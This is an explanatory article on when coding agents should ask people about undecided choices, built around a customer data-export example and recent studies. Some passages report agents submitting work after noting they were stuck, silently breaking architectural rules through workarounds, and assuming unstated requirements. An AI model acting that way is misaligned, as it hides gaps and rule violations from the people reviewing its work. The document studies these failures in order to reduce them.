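The outage decision is a good candidate for a flag. Changing it after release would mean repeating old exports and writing to customers, but before release it might take 20 minutes to rewrite one function. The expected rework before release is 8 minutes, less than the time lost to an interruption, so the agent can choose, carry on and let the reviewer accept or reject the choice. Link access might take an hour to change before release, which makes the expected rework 24 minutes, so it is still worth asking about first.

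Dividing *t* by *C* gives the probability above which asking is worthwhile. That threshold is about 2% for link access after release, so a rough guess at *p* is good enough. For the outage before release it is 50%, and whether to ask depends heavily on the guess.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers the case where one person answers questions from several tasks, and points out that an agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. The export agent could collect the profile and the orders while the product manager thinks about the link.

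If the agent weighs each question separately, thirty questions that each pass the threshold would take five hours of the product manager's time. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) instead gives each task a budget of the user's attention, which the agent must divide among its questions. A budget is sensible for questions about the team's time, but if it runs out before the agent has asked about a possible leak, the feature should wait.

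### Where the arithmetic fails

The arithmetic gives a bad answer for the log line that copies private messages. If the agent estimates a 20% chance of an objection, and deleting the line takes five minutes, the expected loss is one minute of work, so the log line scores lower than the filename.

It is simpler to send decisions that could harm outsiders to a person, and use the calculation for the rest, than to include that harm in *C*. The 480 minutes for link access cover rewriting the code, cancelling the old links and answering customers' emails, but no amount of work recalls an archive that a stranger has downloaded. The team could add a figure for the leak, but it would be valuing harm to customers who have no say in the calculation. With a low figure, the agent could still cause the leak without asking, and a high enough one would make almost every question worth asking.

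The estimate of *p* is the other weak point, because the agent usually supplies it. If the agent puts the chance that the product manager would object to an open link at 1%, the expected loss is 4.8 minutes and it doesn't ask. Dong and colleagues also had the model estimate the probabilities, and their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 settings. Those settings were guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and online shopping, and the researchers had defined in advance how to score each result. For example, they made a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal, whereas the export agent has no score for a leaked order history.

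### Whether agents can tell when to ask

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask when they need to. They took 300 tasks, half of them software changes and half database queries, and planted three to five gaps in each by omitting requirements, making them ambiguous or contradicting them. They rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or guessing. The agent could question a language model playing a person, which supplied the missing information only if the question was about a planted gap. The table gives the results for the software tasks, where a model passed a task if any of three attempts succeeded.

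| Model | Passed with all the information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps resolved | Questions that were about a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The pass rates fall so far partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If an agent has an independent 35% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it resolves all four 1.5% of the time. The share of gaps resolved is more useful to an approver, and it is still low. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may ask more often.

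Claude and Gemini resolved about 60% of the gaps in the database queries. Trinh and colleagues suggest that agents fall back on common patterns in software tasks, even when those are wrong for the project, because they know so much about general engineering practice. This is a good reason to accept only the project's own conventions as an answer, not the agent's idea of what is usual.

The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing, which amounts to setting *p* too low. Claude often detected the gap, but in 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted the work anyway. A better estimate would not have helped in those cases, because Claude didn't act on the one it had.

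Asking everything at the start would not solve the problem either. On the database tasks, Claude resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

The export may be harder still, because Trinh and colleagues planted gaps that stop an agent from completing the task correctly, whereas an export with an open link works for the customer who asked for it.

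*LHAW* (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5 how much the user's time was worth. As the stated value rose, each question the agent asked brought a larger improvement, and the agent distinguished necessary questions from optional ones fairly well. An approver can therefore tell the agent when to interrupt, but the wording matters. One of the paper's prompts allowed an interruption only if going ahead "would lead to a factual failure". Keeping export files forever isn't a factual failure, so an agent that followed this instruction literally would not ask how long to keep them.

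An agent can ask often and still ask at the wrong moments. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask for clarification, measures how often they ask separately from how well they judge when to ask. Its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases, while other methods with similar asking rates had quite different accuracy. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for questions that resolved a gap and penalised irrelevant ones, and the model improved at both asking and completing tasks. A model trained only on database queries also got better at asking on software tasks.

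### Whether more questions protect anyone

Developers seem to want coding agents to ask more often at certain points. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

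Yan's experiment offers some evidence that frequent questions protect people. In it, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. This group saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, and the share of the seven actions it blocked was about 20 percentage points lower.

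The opposing view is that prompts train people to click through them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and 80 of them involved automatic approval. Some users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Van Heesch and colleagues describe a milder form, "fly-by approval", which they compare to dismissing cookie banners. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the most common remedy in products is an "always allow" option, and considers it the worst for long-term security because every click permanently extends what the agent may do. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), the usual alternative is a model that approves actions automatically, and users may have little or no control over it.

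Wu and colleagues found that even among developers who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do so than those who had not (70% against 43%), so knowing about the danger is evidently not enough to make developers review every action closely.

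The evidence doesn't settle the argument. Yan's sessions lasted about 11 minutes, too short to show what months of prompts do to attention, and even participants who were asked to approve every action let through 40% of the overreach. The survey relies on developers' reports of their own habits and cannot show that prompts caused those habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They add that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so a tool shouldn't take it to mean that the person no longer wants to be asked.

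These studies are also about permission for actions such as running a command or reading a file. A decision inside the code usually needs no separate permission. Once a developer allows the agent to edit the export's files, that approval also covers the archive's name and the rule for who can download it. More permission prompts would therefore tire the developer, and none of them would be about who can download the archive.

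The content of the questions probably matters as much as their number. In 31 of the 290 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. "Use a signed URL for the archive?" also leaves out the consequence. The product manager could decide if the question included it: "Anyone who gets this link can download the customer's orders and messages for a week. Should they have to sign in?"

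A team can also defeat the sorting by marking every decision "ask first". Yan's rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about under those rules. If the export team did the same, the product manager would get the question about the link mixed in with minor ones about the archive's name and the email's wording.

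## Settling decisions before the code is written

Somebody has to raise the question of who may open the download link before the product manager can decide it, and the answer is easiest to act on before the agent has written any code. A team can settle a decision in advance by adding the answer to the specification, writing a standing rule, or having the agent ask. A standing rule is an instruction kept in the repository that applies to every task, usually in a file such as `AGENTS.md` that the agent reads when it starts work. Elicitation means getting a person to state a decision by asking about it.

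| Route | When it fits | Main weakness | Use in the export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail in the specification | Somebody already knows the answer, and it belongs to this feature | The text can go out of date when the code changes | How long the file lasts |
| Standing rule | The same answer holds for most features | The agent may overlook the rule or apply it where it doesn't fit | Checking that the data belongs to the customer who asks for it |
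| Question | The answer depends on what people want, and nobody has stated it | It takes a person's time, and covers only what the questioner notices | Whether to send a partial archive |

### Adding detail to the specification

The product manager could replace the two-sentence specification with this one:

> A signed-in customer can request an export of their profile, orders and support messages. The system emails a link to a page where that customer must sign in to download the file. The system deletes the file seven days after sending the email. An export of 40,000 orders must finish within ten minutes.
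>
> NEEDS CLARIFICATION: What does the customer receive if the support provider is unavailable?

This version defines "account data", specifies access, retention and speed, and marks the outage question as undecided. The agent can still choose how to run the job and build the archive. Every sentence describes a checkable result without naming a function or a library.

*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 77.6% of specifications describe how to build the software as well as what it should do. The estimate is based on a language model's judgments of 1,000 documents, sampled from specification files in 266 active public repositories. OpenSpec and Spec Kit account for 89% of the files, and both tools tell users to leave implementation details out.

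Some of the practitioners added detail where they didn't trust the agent to do a complex job well. Others supplied knowledge the agent couldn't infer, such as the error codes of an internal service. In the export, a list of the support provider's error codes would help the agent distinguish a customer with no messages from a failed request.

A more detailed specification is harder to keep consistent with the code, though. Agarwal and colleagues describe two ways a mismatch can arise. Suppose the specification says that a login session expires after 30 minutes. If the agent implements 60, the code has drifted from the specification. If the team later decides on 60 minutes and nobody edits the text, the specification has decayed. An automated comparison can reveal the mismatch in both cases, but a person has to work out which number is right.

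Three quarters of the specifications with implementation detail named things like classes, functions, file paths or library versions, all of which can change while the software's behaviour stays the same. Agarwal and colleagues infer that detailed specifications go out of date sooner. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it, and none of their participants mentioned it as a drawback. Measuring it would require finding changes in behaviour that the specification wasn't updated to reflect, which a count of edits to a file can't show.

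An outdated sentence can mislead an agent more than a person, because the agent may treat it as a current instruction. An O'Reilly article describes projects in which old plans, examples and design documents conflict with the code, and the agent tries to obey all of them. The article recommends deleting design text once the code and tests express the same thing, and keeping what code expresses badly, such as business reasons and safety constraints. For example, "The system deletes the file after seven days, because each archive is another copy of personal data" would still apply after a move to a new storage service, while an instruction to call a particular storage function would be out of date.

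Longer specifications also get less attention. Most interviewees who used these tools, rather than built them, read only parts of the specifications or had another agent review them. If the sentence about retention is on the sixth page of a document that the agent drafted, the product manager may approve the document without seeing that sentence. One team on Reddit reported that working from specifications took about twice as long as direct prompting and used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that AI providers charge for). The team said it couldn't prove the code was any better.

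The right amount of detail depends on the work. The O'Reilly article argues for more detail in predictable jobs, such as moving data between systems, where tests can easily check each requirement. For exploratory work, it suggests stating what must be true and what must never happen, and leaving the rest open. The export is mostly predictable work, so a few more sentences about access and deletion will probably save more time than they take.

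### Checking a specification with EPIC

A template with every section filled in can still leave out what happens during an outage. Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, offer a way to look for such gaps. EPIC is a list of 40 practices, grouped into ten dimensions of quality, for writing specifications, plans and task lists. The researchers derived it in four steps:

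1. They took seven dimensions, such as "unambiguous", "verifiable" and "complete", from ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, an international standard for software requirements. They added three that suit the plans and tasks an agent works from.
2. They scored the documents in 114 public repositories from 0 to 3 on each dimension.
3. For each dimension, they took the top fifth of the repositories and looked for what their documents had in common. They labelled 5,675 passages and sorted the labels into 40 practices.
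4. They compared the practices with 30 blog posts, guides and similar sources, which added nothing new to the list.

At least six of the practices bear directly on unspecified decisions.

| Practice | In the export |
|---|---|
| Mark decisions that nobody has made yet | The line that begins "NEEDS CLARIFICATION" |
| Give a measurable limit and the conditions for it | Ten minutes, for an account with 40,000 orders |
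| State what the work does not include | "The export does not change or delete the original data" |
| Say what to do when something the feature relies on fails | Whether to cancel the export during an outage |
| Cover exceptional cases | What happens if a customer asks for a second export while the first is running |
| Keep track of open items until somebody settles them | A list of open questions, each with the name of the person who will answer |

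A specification can list an edge case without settling how to handle it. In one repository, a table of edge cases had the entry "Filter or robust epsilon" for triangles with almost no area. The author had foreseen the problem, but the agent still had to choose between discarding those triangles and calculating with a small tolerance. An approver can easily mistake an entry like this for a decision.

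One practitioner said their team writes "must" where it used to write "should", because an agent may treat "should" as optional. Fourteen of the 15 practitioners interviewed agreed with using such words consistently.

A majority of the 15 practitioners endorsed every practice on the list. The objections are more informative because they show where experienced people expect the agent to cope. Three disagreed with writing down in advance how to handle failures, and one of them said that an agent will typically ask what to do when something fails. That is optimistic, because the agents in Trinh and colleagues' software tasks resolved few of the planted gaps.

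Claudino and colleagues also checked whether repositories with better specifications had better code. In the top third by specification score, 11.8% of commits were bug fixes, against 20.4% in the bottom third. The top third also had about half as many vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code, but nearly the same number of bugs (0.235 and 0.248 per thousand lines). However, the better-specified projects had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with three, and a larger team may both write better documents and catch more mistakes before they reach the code. The scores also measured the ten dimensions, not the use of the 40 practices. The comparison therefore can't show that adopting EPIC reduces bugs, and the researchers present it as a source of hypotheses.

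EPIC is still useful as a checklist. Forty practices are too many for a feature as small as the export, but an approver could go through the six in the table in a few minutes. The researchers have also packaged the framework as instructions for agents to review a specification and turn open points into questions, but they haven't measured how reliably agents do this.

### Standing rules

If the product manager has to remember to include access checks in every specification, some specification will eventually omit them. A standing rule that applies to all features avoids this. Agarwal and colleagues recommend keeping stable knowledge, such as team conventions and internal interfaces, in shared instruction files. Some practitioners had already added previously unwritten conventions to such files after agents departed from their specifications.

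For the export, the team could write three rules:

When a request to an outside service fails, the code must report the failure to its caller, not return an empty or substitute value as if the request had succeeded. Any code that stores personal data must come with code that deletes it after the retention period given in the specification. If the specification gives none, the agent must ask before writing the code. Every page, link or endpoint that returns a customer's data must require that customer to sign in and check that the data is theirs. The agent must ask before making an exception.

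The rule about failures forbids the function that returned an empty list of messages, but it leaves open whether to cancel the export or send part of it, because that choice depends on the feature. The rule about personal data requires the agent to ask how long to keep the data when the specification gives no period. It doesn't set a number of days, because a suitable period for an export would be too short for an invoice.

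The access rule specifies who can open the link, and its last sentence is there for customers who close their accounts before downloading the export. Without it, an agent that followed the rule strictly would lock those customers out of their own data, and an agent that noticed the problem might remove the check without telling anyone.

A good rule also names something a reviewer can look for. "Handle errors properly" would be useless, because returning an empty list could count as handling the error. The team should leave out anything that concerns a single feature or will soon change. It should also prefer an automatic check where one is possible, such as the hook that blocks outdated dependencies. One practitioner interviewed by Claudino and colleagues said that the checks a team automates and makes mandatory are "the ones that actually get followed".

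#### Whether agents follow the rules

There is little direct evidence on files like `AGENTS.md`, and the most closely related studies have mixed results. Agents mostly ignored the logging instructions that Ouatiti and colleagues studied, but Liao and Xing's guidelines on personal data worked well in their own test. A rule in a real project also competes for the agent's attention with the task and everything else the agent has read.

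Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, tested more closely whether agents follow rules, but put the rules in the task's specification instead of a standing file. In 90 runs, six models built a small task-management service from a specification with six hard rules. For example, the parts of the program that handled users, tasks and comments could never call each other directly, and the program could not use outside packages. Canedo wrote the same specification in five formats, from ordinary prose to code-like declarations. The format made little difference to overall quality for the strongest models, but weaker models generally did better with structured formats than with prose. Automated checks found no broken rules in any Claude Sonnet 4.6 run with the prose specification.

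The exception was a case where a rule got in the way of the work. When somebody comments on a task, the program has to notify the person responsible for it. The comment code doesn't store who that is, and the rules forbid it to get this information from the task code. Agents improvised different workarounds, and some of the runs with prose instructions silently broke a rule, which the automated checks missed. The export has the same kind of conflict when a customer has closed their account. An approver should expect rules to fail in conflicts like these, and the instruction "ask before you make an exception" is most useful there.

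Adding rules can also make the agent worse at its main job. Canedo cites *Constraint Decay*, in which Dente and colleagues added architectural constraints to a fixed specification and saw performance fall by an average of 30 percentage points across 80 tasks. Those constraints governed the structure of whole programs, so three rules about customer data may reduce performance much less. The result is still a good reason to keep the file short and reserve it for decisions that could hurt somebody.

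### Having the agent ask

Neither the longer specification nor the rules settle the outage. Somebody has to ask the product manager, and an experimental tool called Aporia shows what it looks like to organise the work around such questions. Kasibatla, Rothkopf and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, built it as an extension for a popular code editor. A developer would use it for the export as follows:

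1. The developer types a goal, such as "Let customers export their account data".
2. Aporia examines the code and shows yes/no questions, five at a time. One might be "Should customers still receive their other data if the support provider is down?"
3. Opening a question brings up the arguments for yes and for no, with links to the relevant code.
4. The developer dismisses the question or answers it, with a comment if needed, such as "Yes, but the email must say that the messages are missing".
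5. The answer goes into the Decision Bank, a list that the developer can edit at any time. The developer can also add decisions that Aporia didn't ask about.
6. Aporia writes a separate set of tests for each decision. Here, one test would simulate the outage and check the wording of the email.
7. When the developer is satisfied with the list, the agent writes the code and runs the tests.

Aporia's questions take yes/no answers because people in early trials found it tiring to write an answer to every question. This form has a drawback when a decision involves a number. A developer who only wants the file deleted will probably say yes to "Should the system delete the file after 30 days?" and so accept a period that Aporia suggested.

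#### What the study found

Fourteen programmers, six of them professionals, each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code. Both tools ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tasks were to add features to a website for managing academic conferences. One was to control who could see which details of a submitted paper, and the other to produce a ranked list of people eligible to review it. Afterwards, without access to the code, the participants described the policies they had implemented, and the researchers compared the descriptions with what the code did.

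| Measure | Aporia | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Policies described, on average | 10.93 | 10.43 |
| Described policies that the code contradicted | 4.7% | 12.1% |
| Behaviour in the code that the participant never mentioned, on average | 1.71 items | 2.57 items |

Participants also made 2.99 times as many decisions with Aporia, though this count involved some judgement because the researchers divided the messages to Claude Code into separate decisions by hand.

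One participant wrote that users unrelated to a paper could see nothing, but the code let them open the PDF. An approver who believed this would tell customers that their papers were private. Such contradictions were less than half as common with Aporia, a statistically significant difference.

But a contradiction concerns a policy that the participant had thought about. The last row of the table comes closer to measuring silent decisions, because it counts things the code did that the participant left out when asked to describe it. For example, one participant's code sorted the reviewers alphabetically, but the participant's description didn't mention any order. The estimated effect of Aporia was to reduce these omissions by a third, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.124). With only 14 participants, the data are compatible with anything from a 60% reduction to a 12% increase.

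The measure is also imperfect, because someone might know that a list is alphabetical and not think it worth mentioning. Even so, making three times as many decisions did not clearly reduce the surprises people found in the code. The agent may still have decisions to make about the export after an approver has answered thirty questions about it.

Several participants realised how little they had examined Claude Code's plan. Seven voiced doubts while describing the design they had made with it, and one admitted, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan." With Aporia, participants' confidence before describing their design was a good predictor of their confidence afterwards, probably because they had already thought about most of the points. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that specifications in general may help for a similar reason, by making people work out what they want. They propose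 testing this by having developers write a specification and then withholding it from the agent.

However, asking people questions doesn't guarantee that they'll think about their answers. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. Another accepted a limit of three reviewers per paper because the existing code had one, but said they would normally have answered no. Some participants found certain questions irrelevant, too detailed or too obvious, and some couldn't tell when they had answered enough.

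Aporia also handles only decisions that a test can check. It could ask about the outage or the link, but it isn't designed to ask which library builds the archive or who maintains that library. Many participants said they would use Aporia for critical work or when they were unsure what they wanted, and a conventional agent for small edits. That division seems sensible because it reserves questions for cases where the answer matters and nobody has given it yet.

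### Finding out what to ask

Aporia's questions come from a model, which may miss the important ones. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested asked fewer clarifying questions than their programming tasks required. Letting a model reason longer before it answered improved its code but did not make it ask more questions.

*ClarEval* (2026) found three kinds of failure in cases where agents did not clarify ambiguous terms. The most common, when the agent had only one turn, was to assume a likely meaning and write the code. Other agents asked something too vague to answer, such as "Can you provide more details?", or invented a condition, as in "I will assume the data is sorted". An approver can at least respond to an announced assumption, but a product manager asked the vague question about the export will probably reply that the specification is complete.

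#### Comparing several implementations

A more systematic method is to have a model write the program several times and ask about the differences. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, automated this for short functions. Take their example, a request to "sort a list of elements", which doesn't mention the direction:

1. A model writes some test inputs, such as a list of numbers, and the tool makes many small variations of them.
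2. The model writes several solutions to the request.
3. The tool runs every solution on every input and groups the solutions that always give the same output. Here, one group sorts upwards and the other downwards.
4. If there is only one group, the tool treats the request as clear and returns one of the solutions.
5. Otherwise, the model compares a solution from each group and writes a question, such as "Should the sorting be in ascending or descending order?"
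6. The tool adds the answer to the request, and the model writes the final program.

The tool found 140 unclear requests among 427 tasks from MBPP and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people answered the questions. GPT-4 then solved 80.8% of all 427 tasks, up from 71.0%.

This is a clear gain for an old model, but each questionnaire included tests with the expected results, so participants could look up what the author of the task wanted, which a product manager can't do. The experiment shows that a model can make good use of the right answer, but it didn't test whether people can supply one when they have never considered the question.

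Comparing implementations can also improve a specification before the real work starts. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) recommends giving the specification to two engineers or two independent models and checking whether their programs behave the same from the outside. Any difference points to something the specification should resolve. Monperrus also suggests checking whether the specification describes each error and outside request that the generated code handles. This second check needs only one implementation and would catch the empty list of messages even if every version contained it. Monperrus offers both checks as rules of thumb and does not test them.

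#### When every version makes the same choice

The method depends on the model producing different programs when a request is unclear, and as Richter and Papadakis found, it often doesn't. They also tested how this affects a ClarifyGPT-style dialogue. GPT-4.1-mini wrote up to ten versions of each program and asked a question whenever they differed. A second model, which knew the intended program, played the user. The table shows the results for MBPP tasks that other researchers had rewritten to be ambiguous.

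| | Before any question | After one round | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 36.4% | 46.8% | 51.3% |
| Tasks where all versions agreed on a wrong answer | 23.0% | 37.3% | 48.7% |

The questions reduced the share of wrong programs from 63.6% to 48.7%. The second row rises because the dialogue continues until all the versions agree, so any mistake that remains at the end is shared by all the versions. At the start, disagreement between versions would have alerted the user to many of the wrong programs. After the questions, that disagreement is gone, but almost half the programs are still wrong. Clarifying questions can therefore give people more reason to trust a program that is still wrong.

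When the descriptions contradicted themselves, the dialogue achieved very little. Correct programs rose from 11.2% to 13.8%, and unanimous mistakes from 49.7% to 86.2%.

Part of the problem, according to Richter and Papadakis, is that the model can ask only about differences between the programs it has written. Suppose it builds the export ten times, and every version emails a link that anyone can open, but some links last a week and others a month. The tool asks how long the link should last, and the product manager says a week. All ten versions now agree, so the tool never asks who should be able to open the link.

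Writing more versions helps, but slowly. If a model produces a particular reading with probability *q*, the chance that *n* versions all miss it is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

A reading of the specification that appears in 5% of versions has a 60% chance of being absent from a set of ten. A team would need about 300 versions for a 95% chance of catching a reading that appears in 1% of them. Richter and Papadakis report a cost of $391 for the 378 short MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or about a dollar per function. Three hundred versions of a whole feature would cost far more, and the team would have to set up an outage and a large account to compare them. The comparison would still not reveal a choice that the model makes every time.

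If a team does build the export twice, preferably with different models, it should compare the archives, open each link in a browser that isn't signed in, read both dependency lists, and check what each version leaves in storage. An input that makes the two versions behave differently is worth keeping as a decision pin.

#### Questions that don't depend on disagreement

For most features, it takes less work to start from a fixed list of topics: failures, large accounts, retention, access and dependencies. A list can include rate limits, for example, even if every version of the program leaves them out. But it covers only the kinds of problem the team already knows about, so the team should add to it after each surprise.

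A model can then look for what the list has missed, preferably before any code exists, because Mitsui's reviewer did much better without the code. The O'Reilly article suggests giving the draft to a different agent and asking it how a program could meet the written criteria but violate their intent. For the export, a good reviewer might answer that the system could delete the file after seven days but leave the temporary copies. Someone still has to sort the reviewer's list before it reaches the product manager.

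Some ambiguities will still appear only during implementation. For instance, the agent may discover that the support provider's messages include notes written by staff. Under the specification, customers get their "support messages", but the fixed list has no entry for staff notes. The instructions should therefore tell the agent to stop and ask whenever a new question could affect who sees a person's data, even after the product manager has approved everything else.

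## Recording the decisions the agent made

Suppose the agent finds the staff notes among the support messages and stops to ask whether customers should receive them. The product manager types "no, leave those out", and the agent continues. Six months later, another agent working on the export notices that some messages are missing from the archive and puts them back. It couldn't have known that somebody had decided to exclude them, because nobody kept the chat containing the answer.

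A decision record keeps each decision where the next person or agent will look for it, and gives reviewers one place to find the choices the agent made without asking. Few teams seem to have anything like this. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 41 of 203 developers (20%) reported logging or auditing what their agents do, and a log of commands may not explain any of the agent's decisions.

### What an agent's record has to add

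Nygard's architecture decision record (ADR) is a short text file kept with the code. It has five parts: a title, a status (such as proposed, accepted or superseded), the context that made a decision necessary, the decision itself, and its consequences, including the unwelcome ones. Van Heesch and colleagues attribute its popularity to how easy it is to adopt, and note that it works less well for complicated decisions.

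Nygard's format works because the people who made a decision usually write the record, often after arguing about it. With an agent's record, a reader can't assume that there was an argument or that anybody agreed with the result. The record therefore needs some additions:

- what the specification covered and what it omitted, so that a reader can distinguish a requirement from the agent's choice
- the code that the decision governs
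- the alternatives, which have no section of their own in Nygard's format
- the name of the person who accepted the decision
- a status that changes to "accepted" only when a person accepts it, not when the agent finishes the code.

*(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on the ethics of coding agents, also recommends recording which agent and configuration produced each change, though nobody has tested its advice with teams.

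### A record for the export link

While building the download page, the agent discovers that closing an account deletes the login immediately, which locks out customers who leave before downloading their export. It follows the team's standing rule on access and asks what to do. The finished record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | 14. Exports for customers who are closing their account |
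| Status | Accepted |
| Specification covers | Customers must sign in to download the file. The system deletes the file seven days after sending the email. |
| Specification omits | What happens if the customer closes the account before downloading |
| Context | Closing an account deletes the login at once, so the emailed link becomes useless. |
| Decision | If an export is waiting, the account closes when the customer downloads the file or when the file expires, whichever comes first. Until then, the customer can sign in only to download it. |
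| Alternatives | Email a link that works for 24 hours without a login. Close the account at once and discard the export. |
| Reason | "People who are leaving are the ones who need this most, and I don't want order histories behind an open link." (P. Okafor) |
| Consequences | The company keeps a departing customer's data for up to a week longer. The account page has to explain the delay. |
| Code governed | `close_account` in `accounts/closure.py`; `download_export` in `exports/download.py` |
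| Tested | Closing an account while an export is waiting |
| Not tested | Closing an account while the system is still building the export |
| Raised by | The coding agent (with its model and version), while building the download page |
| Accepted by | P. Okafor, product manager, 3 November 2026 |
| Review if | The company changes how long it keeps export files |

The entry under "Specification omits" is worth copying into the specification, because an agent that rebuilds the feature from the old text would face the same question. The record identifies the code by function name because line numbers change when the file is edited.

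A record with fifteen fields is reasonable for a decision that affects people's access to their own data. For a choice that the agent only has to log, such as using the archive library already in the project, three lines giving the choice, the alternative and the code are enough.

### Extracting records from finished code

An agent won't record a choice it doesn't notice making. The agent that left support messages out of the archive probably never treated the empty list as a decision. AssumptionMiner, Wu's experimental tool, instead searches the code for choices that the request didn't require.

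Take the code from Wu's login example, which hashes passwords with MD5, keeps sessions in memory, and issues tokens that are plain random identifiers with no signature or expiry. AssumptionMiner handles it as follows:

1. The tool gives a model the request and the code, and instructs it to audit the code as an expert engineer would. The model lists every design decision that the request didn't require, with at least one realistic alternative for each.
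2. In the same reply, the model turns its list into records. Each record has an identifier, one of the six categories, a description, a reason, the alternatives, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a severity of low, medium or high. The MD5 record goes under security, with bcrypt as its first alternative.
3. A separate program links each record to code. It parses the code into a syntax tree, which represents a program as nested parts, so that a function contains statements and a statement may contain a call. It searches only the kinds of part that suit the record's category, such as `except` clauses for error handling, and keeps those that contain a word from the record. If a match is long, the program narrows it.
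4. The developer sees the records as coloured cards beside the code, accepts four of them, and changes "MD5" to "bcrypt" in the fifth.
5. The tool sends a model the linked code with five lines on either side, along with the old and new descriptions. It puts the rewritten code back and leaves the rest of the file alone.

#### When the records are written

In the introduction, Wu describes a single step that generates both the code and the records. But the algorithm and the prompt both take finished code as input, so the model that writes the records is reading code that already exists, and it could be a different model from the one that wrote the code.

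This lets a team run the tool on any code, including a colleague's, but it also means that the "reason" field contains a guess. A model can identify MD5 in the code and list better methods, and a developer can check both, but the code doesn't show why the first model chose MD5.

#### How many decisions it finds

Wu measures extraction with F1, which combines two quantities. Precision (*P*) is the share of the tool's records that are right, and recall (*R*) is the share of the decisions on a reference list that the tool finds. Then

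F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The best combination of openly available models had a precision of 0.810 and a recall of 0.823, for an F1 of 0.816 (a perfect tool scores 1). But this measure counts a record as right if its category matches that of an entry on the reference list. If the list contains the MD5 choice and the tool reports only that tokens never expire, the tool gets full credit, because both are security decisions.

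When the record also had to name the same decision, F1 fell to 0.66. If precision and recall are about equal, roughly a third of the tool's records match nothing on the list, and the tool misses roughly a third of the listed decisions. The matches came from an automatic comparison of the descriptions, which agreed with human judgement on 24 of 30 sample pairs.

The reference list is a weak standard. GPT-4o wrote it, and developers checked only 30 of the 180 tasks, so the scores largely measure agreement with GPT-4o. The individual open models scored only about 0.5 on security, a figure based on five reference decisions.

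The combination that scored 0.816 also keeps only the most confident record in each category, a limitation that matters more for a feature than for a ten-line function. In the export, the access rule, the rate limit and the location of the provider's access key are all security decisions, so the tool would report one of them and drop the other two.

#### Changing a decision afterwards

For the 109 records that people had checked, the lines of code linked to each record overlapped sufficiently with the correct ones 56.9% of the time. A plain keyword search reached 60.6%, and asking a model to find the lines reached 64.2%.

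Rewriting only the linked code kept changes smaller. Wu measured each change as the number of characters that differed divided by the length of the longer version. In the switch from MD5 to bcrypt, this was 0.40 when the model rewrote only the linked code and 0.85 when it rewrote everything. The averages across the benchmark were 0.24 and 0.55.

However, the code produced by these small edits failed to compile in about 17% of tasks, while the code from every other method always compiled. Most failures occurred because a change to one decision broke the code for another. For instance, switching to bcrypt can break the lines that reject a wrong password, since they were written for the old hash. Code can also compile and still be wrong, and Wu didn't test whether the revised code worked.

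Giving the model the whole file and asking for one change produced somewhat larger edits (0.31 on average) that always compiled. This looks like the better choice for now, especially for a decision that affects two files, like the one about closing accounts. AssumptionMiner doesn't yet handle multi-file projects.

### Where the record appears and what it can block

*Automated Decision Logs in AI-Assisted Coding* (2024) proposed telling the AI to keep a file called `fyi.md` explaining what it did and why, and warned developers to check the file regularly. Later proposals are more structured and put the record in different places.

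*Agent Decision Records (AgDR)*, by the developer me2resh, adapts the architecture decision record (ADR) for agents. The agent creates a file in the project's `docs/agdr` folder whenever it compares options, chooses a library or picks a pattern. The file lists the options with their advantages and drawbacks, along with the agent, the model and the time. Because the file is in the repository, reviewers can read it in the same diff as the code.

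The format has no field for who accepted the decision. Its status can be "proposed", "executed" or "superseded", and "executed" means only that the agent went ahead. In the sample record, an agent chooses the testing tool Vitest over Jest for a new project and lists "Tests run 3-5x faster" as a consequence, with no source for the figure. The format's list of occasions for writing a record would cover the choice of archive library for the export, but it wouldn't cover keeping files forever, because an agent that never writes deletion code has compared no options.

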